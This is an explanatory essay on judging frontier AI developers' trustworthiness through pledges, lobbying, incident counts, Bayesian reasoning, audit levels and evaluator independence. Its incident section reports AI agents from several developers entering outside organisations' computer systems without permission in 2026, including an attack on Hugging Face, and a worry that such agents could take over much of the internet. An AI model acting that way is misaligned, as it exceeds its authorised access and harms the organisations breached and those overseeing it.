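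A developer's influence can also lead others to retreat from safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's original policy let it relax its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. According to Williams and Freund, the second version, from October 2024, widened this exception to include cases where a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a clause about rivals in April 2025, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026.

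This order of events doesn't prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic, since both faced the same competition. But if we credit Anthropic for OpenAI's framework because it came after Anthropic's, we should also consider holding Anthropic partly responsible for OpenAI's exception. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use Anthropic's latest change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the reports and published goals that Anthropic introduced.

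In its new policy, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and can match them at a comparable cost. If every developer made this promise, one company's improvement could spread to the others, but some company would still have to improve first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said that they could support a slowdown or pause if the other leading developers stop too, but none has offered to go first.

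### Positions on AI law, and the money behind them

If a developer would lose too much by being careful when its competitors aren't, a law that binds all of them would solve the problem. If a developer says it is in this position but works against such laws, we have reason to doubt what it says.

In 2025 OpenAI asked for less regulation than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly recommended two years earlier. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, and in May Altman told senators that requiring official approval before release would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind for good reasons, such as growing competition from China.

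Anthropic's public positions and its conduct have matched more closely. In June 2025, Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Before California's SB 53 passed, the company endorsed the bill, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In 2024, however, Anthropic asked for a stricter California bill to be narrowed before it would say that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed that bill, and the governor vetoed it.

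The amount a company spends on lobbying doesn't show which policies it supports. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million of federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta about $26 million. The official forms list the bills that lobbyists discussed but not which side they took, so two companies with opposite aims can file nearly identical reports.

Election spending is easier to interpret, because the groups that receive the money usually say what they want. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light national rules over a patchwork of state laws, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is among its largest donors. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York politician who sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. OpenAI, however, spoke in favour of that law when the governor signed it. Brockman gave the money as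 an individual, so his donation doesn't prove what OpenAI's position is, but the group's opponents can reasonably ask whether the donation or the company's statement better reflects what its leaders want. Meta planned to spend $65 million through its own political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of frightening people to get rules that would help it against competitors. A company can gain from rules it already follows, but California's SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does little to keep small competitors out. The accusation would be more convincing if the law imposed its fixed costs on every developer.

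The Future of Life Institute concluded that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic on different grounds, arguing that if only regulation can solve the problem that led the company to drop its pledge, it should campaign harder for regulation than it did in early 2026. Amodei's November proposal goes further, with legal requirements for risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to control the pace of development across the whole frontier.

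None of this shows how much any company changed the law. The Senate removed the ten-year ban from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1, so the ban would probably have failed without Anthropic's opposition. A developer's influence is easier to see in the text of a bill if legislators publish the changes the developer asked for and the vote was close enough for its support to matter.

### Counting the incidents of 2026

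In 2026 AI agents from more than one developer got into outside organisations' computer systems without permission. Ranking the developers by their number of incidents could easily put them in the wrong order, even though the incidents are real outcomes that the developers failed to prevent.

Anyone counting incidents has to decide what a single incident is. An attack by hundreds of agents on one company could be a single incident or hundreds. A count also gives the same weight to an agent that looks around an outside system and leaves as to one that steals data.

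A developer that runs more agents has more chances for something to go wrong. Its number of customers is a poor measure of this exposure when incidents happen during training and testing. The number of hours its agents work with access to outside tools would be a better measure, but developers don't routinely publish that figure.

Disclosure is even harder to account for, because usually only the developer has a full record of what its agents did, and searching that record thoroughly makes the developer look worse. These invented figures show how much the two problems can matter together.

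| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents it reports | 9 | 3 |
| Share of its incidents that it finds and reports | 90% | 30% |
| Actual incidents | 10 | 10 |
| Agent-hours | 5 million | 1 million |
| Actual incidents per million agent-hours | 2 | 10 |

Developer B's agents cause five times as many incidents per hour as Developer A's, but a journalist who counted reports would call Developer A three times as dangerous. We can't correct for this difference in reporting in the real incidents of 2026, because nobody outside the developers knows what share each one reports. A legal duty to report would help if it defined an incident the same way for everyone and if inspectors could check the logs of companies that reported nothing.

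Even a perfect count of past damage would leave out the harm that near misses could have caused. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If an incident had even a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, its expected cost was $1 billion, even if it actually caused little damage. The 1% is invented, and estimates of this kind will be rough, but without them a developer that avoided damage by luck would look safe.

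### One developer, two counterfactuals

Even if we knew all the benefits and harms an AI developer had caused, we would still need to decide what would have happened without it, and that decision can change the estimated effect from good to bad.

In this invented example, a disaster would reduce wellbeing by 1,000 units. The table shows the next ten years in a world with a careful developer and in two possible worlds without it.

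| World | Benefits | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The careful developer exists | 60 | 5% | 50 | 10 |
| A less careful rival takes its place | 60 | 8% | 80 | −20 |
| Nobody takes its place and the field moves more slowly | 45 | 2% | 20 | 25 |

The developer makes the world 30 units better compared with the less careful rival (10 − (−20)), but 15 units worse compared with the slower field (10 − 25). Its conduct is the same in both comparisons, so its supporters and critics could agree on what it did and still disagree about whether it does good.

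We can combine the two by weighting each by its probability. If p is the chance that a rival would have taken the developer's place, the developer's expected effect is 30p − 15(1 − p), which is positive when p is more than one-third. How careful the developer is also matters. If its presence meant a 7% chance of disaster instead of 5%, it would be only 10 units better than the rival and 35 units worse than the slower field. Its expected effect would then be positive only if p were above 78%.

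The value of p also depends on the decision being judged. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, few companies were training very large language models, so the field might realistically have moved more slowly if they had not founded another. If Anthropic closed today, its rivals would quickly hire its staff and rent its chips, so a less careful replacement is more likely. Founding the company could therefore have been a mistake even if closing it now would also be a mistake. If the decision is whether to release one new model a few months early, replacement hardly matters, and the main thing to estimate is how much sooner rivals would release their own models as a result.

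## Combining the evidence into a judgement

Most organisations have a mixed record. In one week of February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause but kept its limits on military use, even though doing so hurt the company. Anyone deciding whether to trust such a company has to weigh the favourable evidence against the unfavourable and say how confident they are in their judgement.

### Updating the odds

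Bayes' rule does this with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 50% chance means odds of 1, and a 75% chance means odds of 3 (0.75 ÷ 0.25). We start with the odds that the base rate suggests and multiply them by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

Suppose we want to know whether an organisation is good, meaning it meets a standard we set before looking at its results. Half of similar organisations meet the standard, so we start at odds of 1 to 1. We learn that it publishes a value statement, once made a sacrifice to keep a promise, and has broken another. All the percentages for good organisations and others are invented.

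| Evidence | Good organisations | Others | Likelihood ratio | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1.00 | 50% |
| Value statement | 85% | 80% | 1.06 | 1.06 | 52% |
| Costly act | 60% | 20% | 3.00 | 3.19 | 76% |
| Broken commitment | 20% | 50% | 0.40 | 1.28 | 56% |

The value statement hardly matters, because nearly everyone publishes one. The broken commitment cancels most of what the costly act added.

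A critic could reasonably choose less favourable inputs. She might think that only 30% of such organisations are good, and that value statements are equally common in both groups. Because the costly act also brought good publicity, she might expect it from 50% of good organisations and 30% of others. She might expect a broken commitment from 20% of good organisations and 60% of others. These inputs give odds of 0.43 × 1 × 1.67 × 0.33, or about 0.24, which is a 19% probability that the organisation is good.

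Both people know the same facts. If the critic had changed only the starting point, she would have got 35%, and if she had changed only the ratios, 36%. They therefore need to investigate both how often organisations of this kind turn out well and how often bad ones do what this one did. Until they know more, a range of 19% to 56% describes their knowledge better than either figure alone.

Nobody should start with a probability of 0% or 100% that a company is good. Odds of zero stay at zero whatever we multiply them by, so someone who is already certain that a company is good or bad can't learn anything from its conduct.

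### When several sources are really one

We can multiply these ratios only if each piece of evidence adds information that the others don't. Suppose three raters each approve of 60% of good organisations and 30% of others, a ratio of 2. If they investigate separately, three favourable ratings have a combined ratio of 8 (2 × 2 × 2) and raise the probability that an organisation is good from 50% to 89%. If the second and third raters copy the first, the ratio stays at 2 and the probability rises only to 67%.

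Real raters are usually only partly independent. Suppose the second and third each have an 80% chance of repeating the first rater's verdict, because they read the same company reports, and otherwise judge for themselves. After a favourable first rating, each will then approve of a good organisation 92% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) and of another organisation 86% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3). All three will approve of 51% of good organisations (0.6 × 0.92²) and 22% of others (0.3 × 0.86²). The combined ratio is about 2.3, which gives a 70% probability that the organisation is good, only 3 percentage points higher than after the first rating alone.

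Ratings of AI developers often draw on overlapping evidence. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. The three assessments that ranked OpenAI and Anthropic highest all drew mainly on what companies publish, so together they should count for little more than one favourable rating.

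We can avoid counting evidence twice by tracing each item back to whoever first recorded it. Ten articles about one leaked memo count as one observation. An inspector's report and a worker's account of the same factory can count as two if neither relied on the other.

### What "reliably" demands

A developer that has kept 30 promises and broken none looks reliable. But even if it would break 10% of its promises in the long run, it would have about a 4% chance of keeping 30 in a row (0.9³⁰). The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a run would have a 5% chance:

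upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

For long records, dividing 3 by the number of promises gives nearly the same answer. A developer would therefore have to keep about 300 promises and break none before we could put the upper bound at 1%.

The best guess is lower than the upper bound. If we started by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after 30 kept promises we would give the next one about a 3% chance of failing (1 in 32). But a developer that breaks one promise in 20 still has a 21% chance of keeping all 30, so a perfect record doesn't rule out occasional failures.

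These figures also assume that all promises are equally hard to keep. If 27 of the 30 only required the developer to publish something, and 3 required it to give up money or time, we have only three observations of whether it keeps hard promises. The upper bound on the rate at which it breaks them is then 63% (1 − 0.05^(1/3)).

Tests of AI models have a similar weakness. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that we can learn much from the results about settings that weren't tested.

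A good record is least informative about rare disasters. If one developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year and another has a 1% chance, the first will avoid one for ten years 99% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Ten years without a disaster therefore have a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 in favour of the safer developer, although the other is ten times as dangerous. We would learn more from their safeguards and near misses, which Brundage and colleagues note are often early warnings in safety-critical industries such as aviation.

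### Nine developers are too few

Another approach is to look for a pattern across developers, such as whether those with better safety grades have fewer incidents for each hour their agents work. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies. The usual test of a correlation r among n companies is:

t = r × √(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²)

With nine developers, a correlation is significant at the usual 5% level only if t is above 2.36 or below −2.36, which requires a correlation of at least about 0.67 in either direction. A true correlation of 0.5 would be useful to know about, but a study of nine developers would miss it roughly seven times in ten. A correlation of 0.3 would need 44 developers to reach significance, and there aren't that many at the frontier.

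Even a statistically significant result would leave the strength of the link uncertain. For a correlation of 0.67 among nine companies, the 95% confidence interval runs from just above 0 to about 0.92, so the link could be very weak or very strong.

The rankings of eight companies on their White House promises and on their safety frameworks had a correlation of 0.86. That is high enough to count as agreement, but both rankings are based on documents, and their agreement doesn't show that either predicts harm. For now, we have to study each developer in detail and take base rates from fields with more organisations, such as hospitals.

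### A scorecard fixed in advance

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests turning a developer's framework into a list of controls and checking whether each one is in place. For example, a promise to test models before release could become "every release has a test report dated before it". A reviewer who agreed to that wording in advance can't accept a report that the developer wrote after the release.

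They distinguish this kind of compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to manage the risks. A scorecard should include both, because otherwise a developer could get full marks for following a weak framework.

| Evidence | Source | Who controls it | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments that outsiders can check | Dated copies of policies | The developer | Better if it adds thresholds and deadlines, worse if it removes them without an equivalent |
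| Conduct when a promise was costly | Contracts, court records, journalism | Partly outsiders | Better if it accepts a large loss that nobody forced on it, worse if it drops the promise just before it binds |
| Compliance with its framework | A review of internal records | The developer grants access, the reviewer writes the findings | Worse if a release skipped a required test, or if the developer refuses access without good reason |
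| Adequacy of the framework | Experts with no stake in the developer | The experts | Worse if the safeguards would fail even when staff follow them |
| Incidents and near misses | Victims' logs, regulators' files, the developer's reports | Shared | Better if the rate falls while reporting stays equally thorough, worse if the developer hid an incident |
| Effects on users and others | Independent measurement | Outsiders | Better or worse depending on how people fare compared with the next-best product |
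| Effects on rivals and laws | Release dates, rivals' policies, drafts of bills | No single party | Better if rivals copy its safeguards, worse if they cut testing to keep up |

Before collecting evidence, we should write down the starting probability and a likelihood ratio for each possible result, and put evidence with the same origin in a single row. Otherwise we may be tempted to call a broken promise minor once we know who broke it.

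The verdict also needs an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want findings to lapse automatically when the main assumptions behind them stop being true.

### What an outside check can find

When the scorecard leaves too much doubt, an outside check can help more than rereading the same documents. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit for AI developers, though their cost estimates are very uncertain.

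| Level | Typical length | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice, deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Negligence, gaps between policy and practice, cherry-picked results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
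| 3. High | Years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought level 3 was at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible. Several of the 48 contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and so might benefit from more demand for audits. But they also describe the limits of each level, which makes it harder to oversell the cheaper audits.

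The developer in the first example has a 56% chance of being good. Suppose 95% of good developers would pass an audit at either level 1 or level 2, while 80% of the others would pass at level 1 and 20% at level 2.

| Result | After a level 1 audit | After a level 2 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 60% | 86% |
| Fail | 24% | 7% |

A pass at level 1 hardly changes the verdict, because most bad developers would pass too. A failure is much more informative, even at that level.

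A short visit can also leave investigators with more material than they can read. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than people's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but this admission comes from the researchers' own report.

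Deeper audits carry security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents linked to third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A developer therefore has a legitimate reason to vet auditors and record which files they open, but not to decide what they conclude.

Who does the checking also matters. More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have no other significant business with the developers they assess, and no payment that depends on their findings. They also want evaluators to have protection from retaliation and access equivalent to a highly privileged employee's.

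Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, considers the forum's longer written standard full of loopholes. Evaluators are asked whether they currently work for the company or its direct competitors, so someone who left last month or is waiting for a job offer can truthfully answer no. He reports that one evaluator on a METR assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company at the time. By comparison, the journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

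A conflict of interest doesn't show that a finding is wrong, and banning everyone who has worked for a developer would exclude many of the people who understand its systems. But an assessor who hopes for a job or another invitation has a reason to be lenient, so we should give less weight to their praise and needn't discount their criticism in the same way. Money from a developer's rival could give an assessor a reason to be harsh. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

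### One verdict, three decisions

A customer, a job-seeker and a regulator could all accept the 56% and still act differently, because they have different things to gain and lose.

For a customer, we can simplify by treating the verdict as the chance that the developer's product is safe to use. If p is that chance, buying makes sense when:

p × gain > (1 − p) × loss, or p > loss ÷ (gain + loss)

An advertising agency that wants help with first drafts might gain about as much from a good product as it would lose from a bad one. Its threshold is 50%, so it can buy at 56%. A hospital might lose nine times as much as it gains, so its threshold is 90%. Even the 86% reached after a pass at level 2 would be too low. But if doctors checked every answer and this cut the possible loss to three times the gain, the threshold would fall to 75% and the hospital could buy after a pass at level 2.

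A large customer can demand an outside report on the version it will use, and notice of any change. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving a model a new tool or loosening a filter can change its risks even if the model stays the same. The customer should also insist on seeing the result, because in the most basic option Homewood and colleagues describe, a company publicly acknowledges only that a review took place, which it could do even if it failed. Someone with a monthly subscription can't negotiate any of this, but can choose a developer that publishes such reports.

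A job-seeker has to judge her own effect as well as the company's. She should compare what she would do there with what the next candidate would do, and with her other options. She might reasonably join a developer with a 19% chance of being good if she had the power to stop an unsafe release, and turn down one with an 86% chance if the job was to speed up work she considers dangerous.

A job-seeker can't order an audit, but she can ask to see the findings of the last one under a confidentiality agreement. Homewood and colleagues suggest giving employees lightly redacted reports on those terms. She can also ask current and former staff whether they can speak to evaluators alone. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety employees OpenAI fired, said that his former colleagues were afraid to speak, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). He said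 he was fired because of how he had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. A job-seeker can ask what contact with evaluators a company's rules allow, and get the answer in writing before she signs.

A regulator should often inspect developers that it thinks are probably good. If an inspection costs 1 unit and would prevent 20 units of harm at a bad developer, it is worth doing whenever the chance that the developer is bad exceeds 5% (1 ÷ 20). A developer judged 86% likely to be good still has a 14% chance of being bad, so it should be inspected. But to punish a developer, the regulator needs proof that it broke a particular rule, no matter how likely the developer is to be bad.

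Regulators can also demand by law what customers and employees can only request. CNA reported that the signatories of the voluntary White House accord agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. A law could instead require level 2 audits of the most advanced developers and give inspectors the right to see internal records.

The law should also stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. A regulator could assign auditors at random and pay them from a common pool, as Duflo and colleagues did in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body that would oversee auditors and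 could revoke their accreditation. They think auditors should count it against a developer if it refuses access without an adequate reason, as standards for financial audits already allow.
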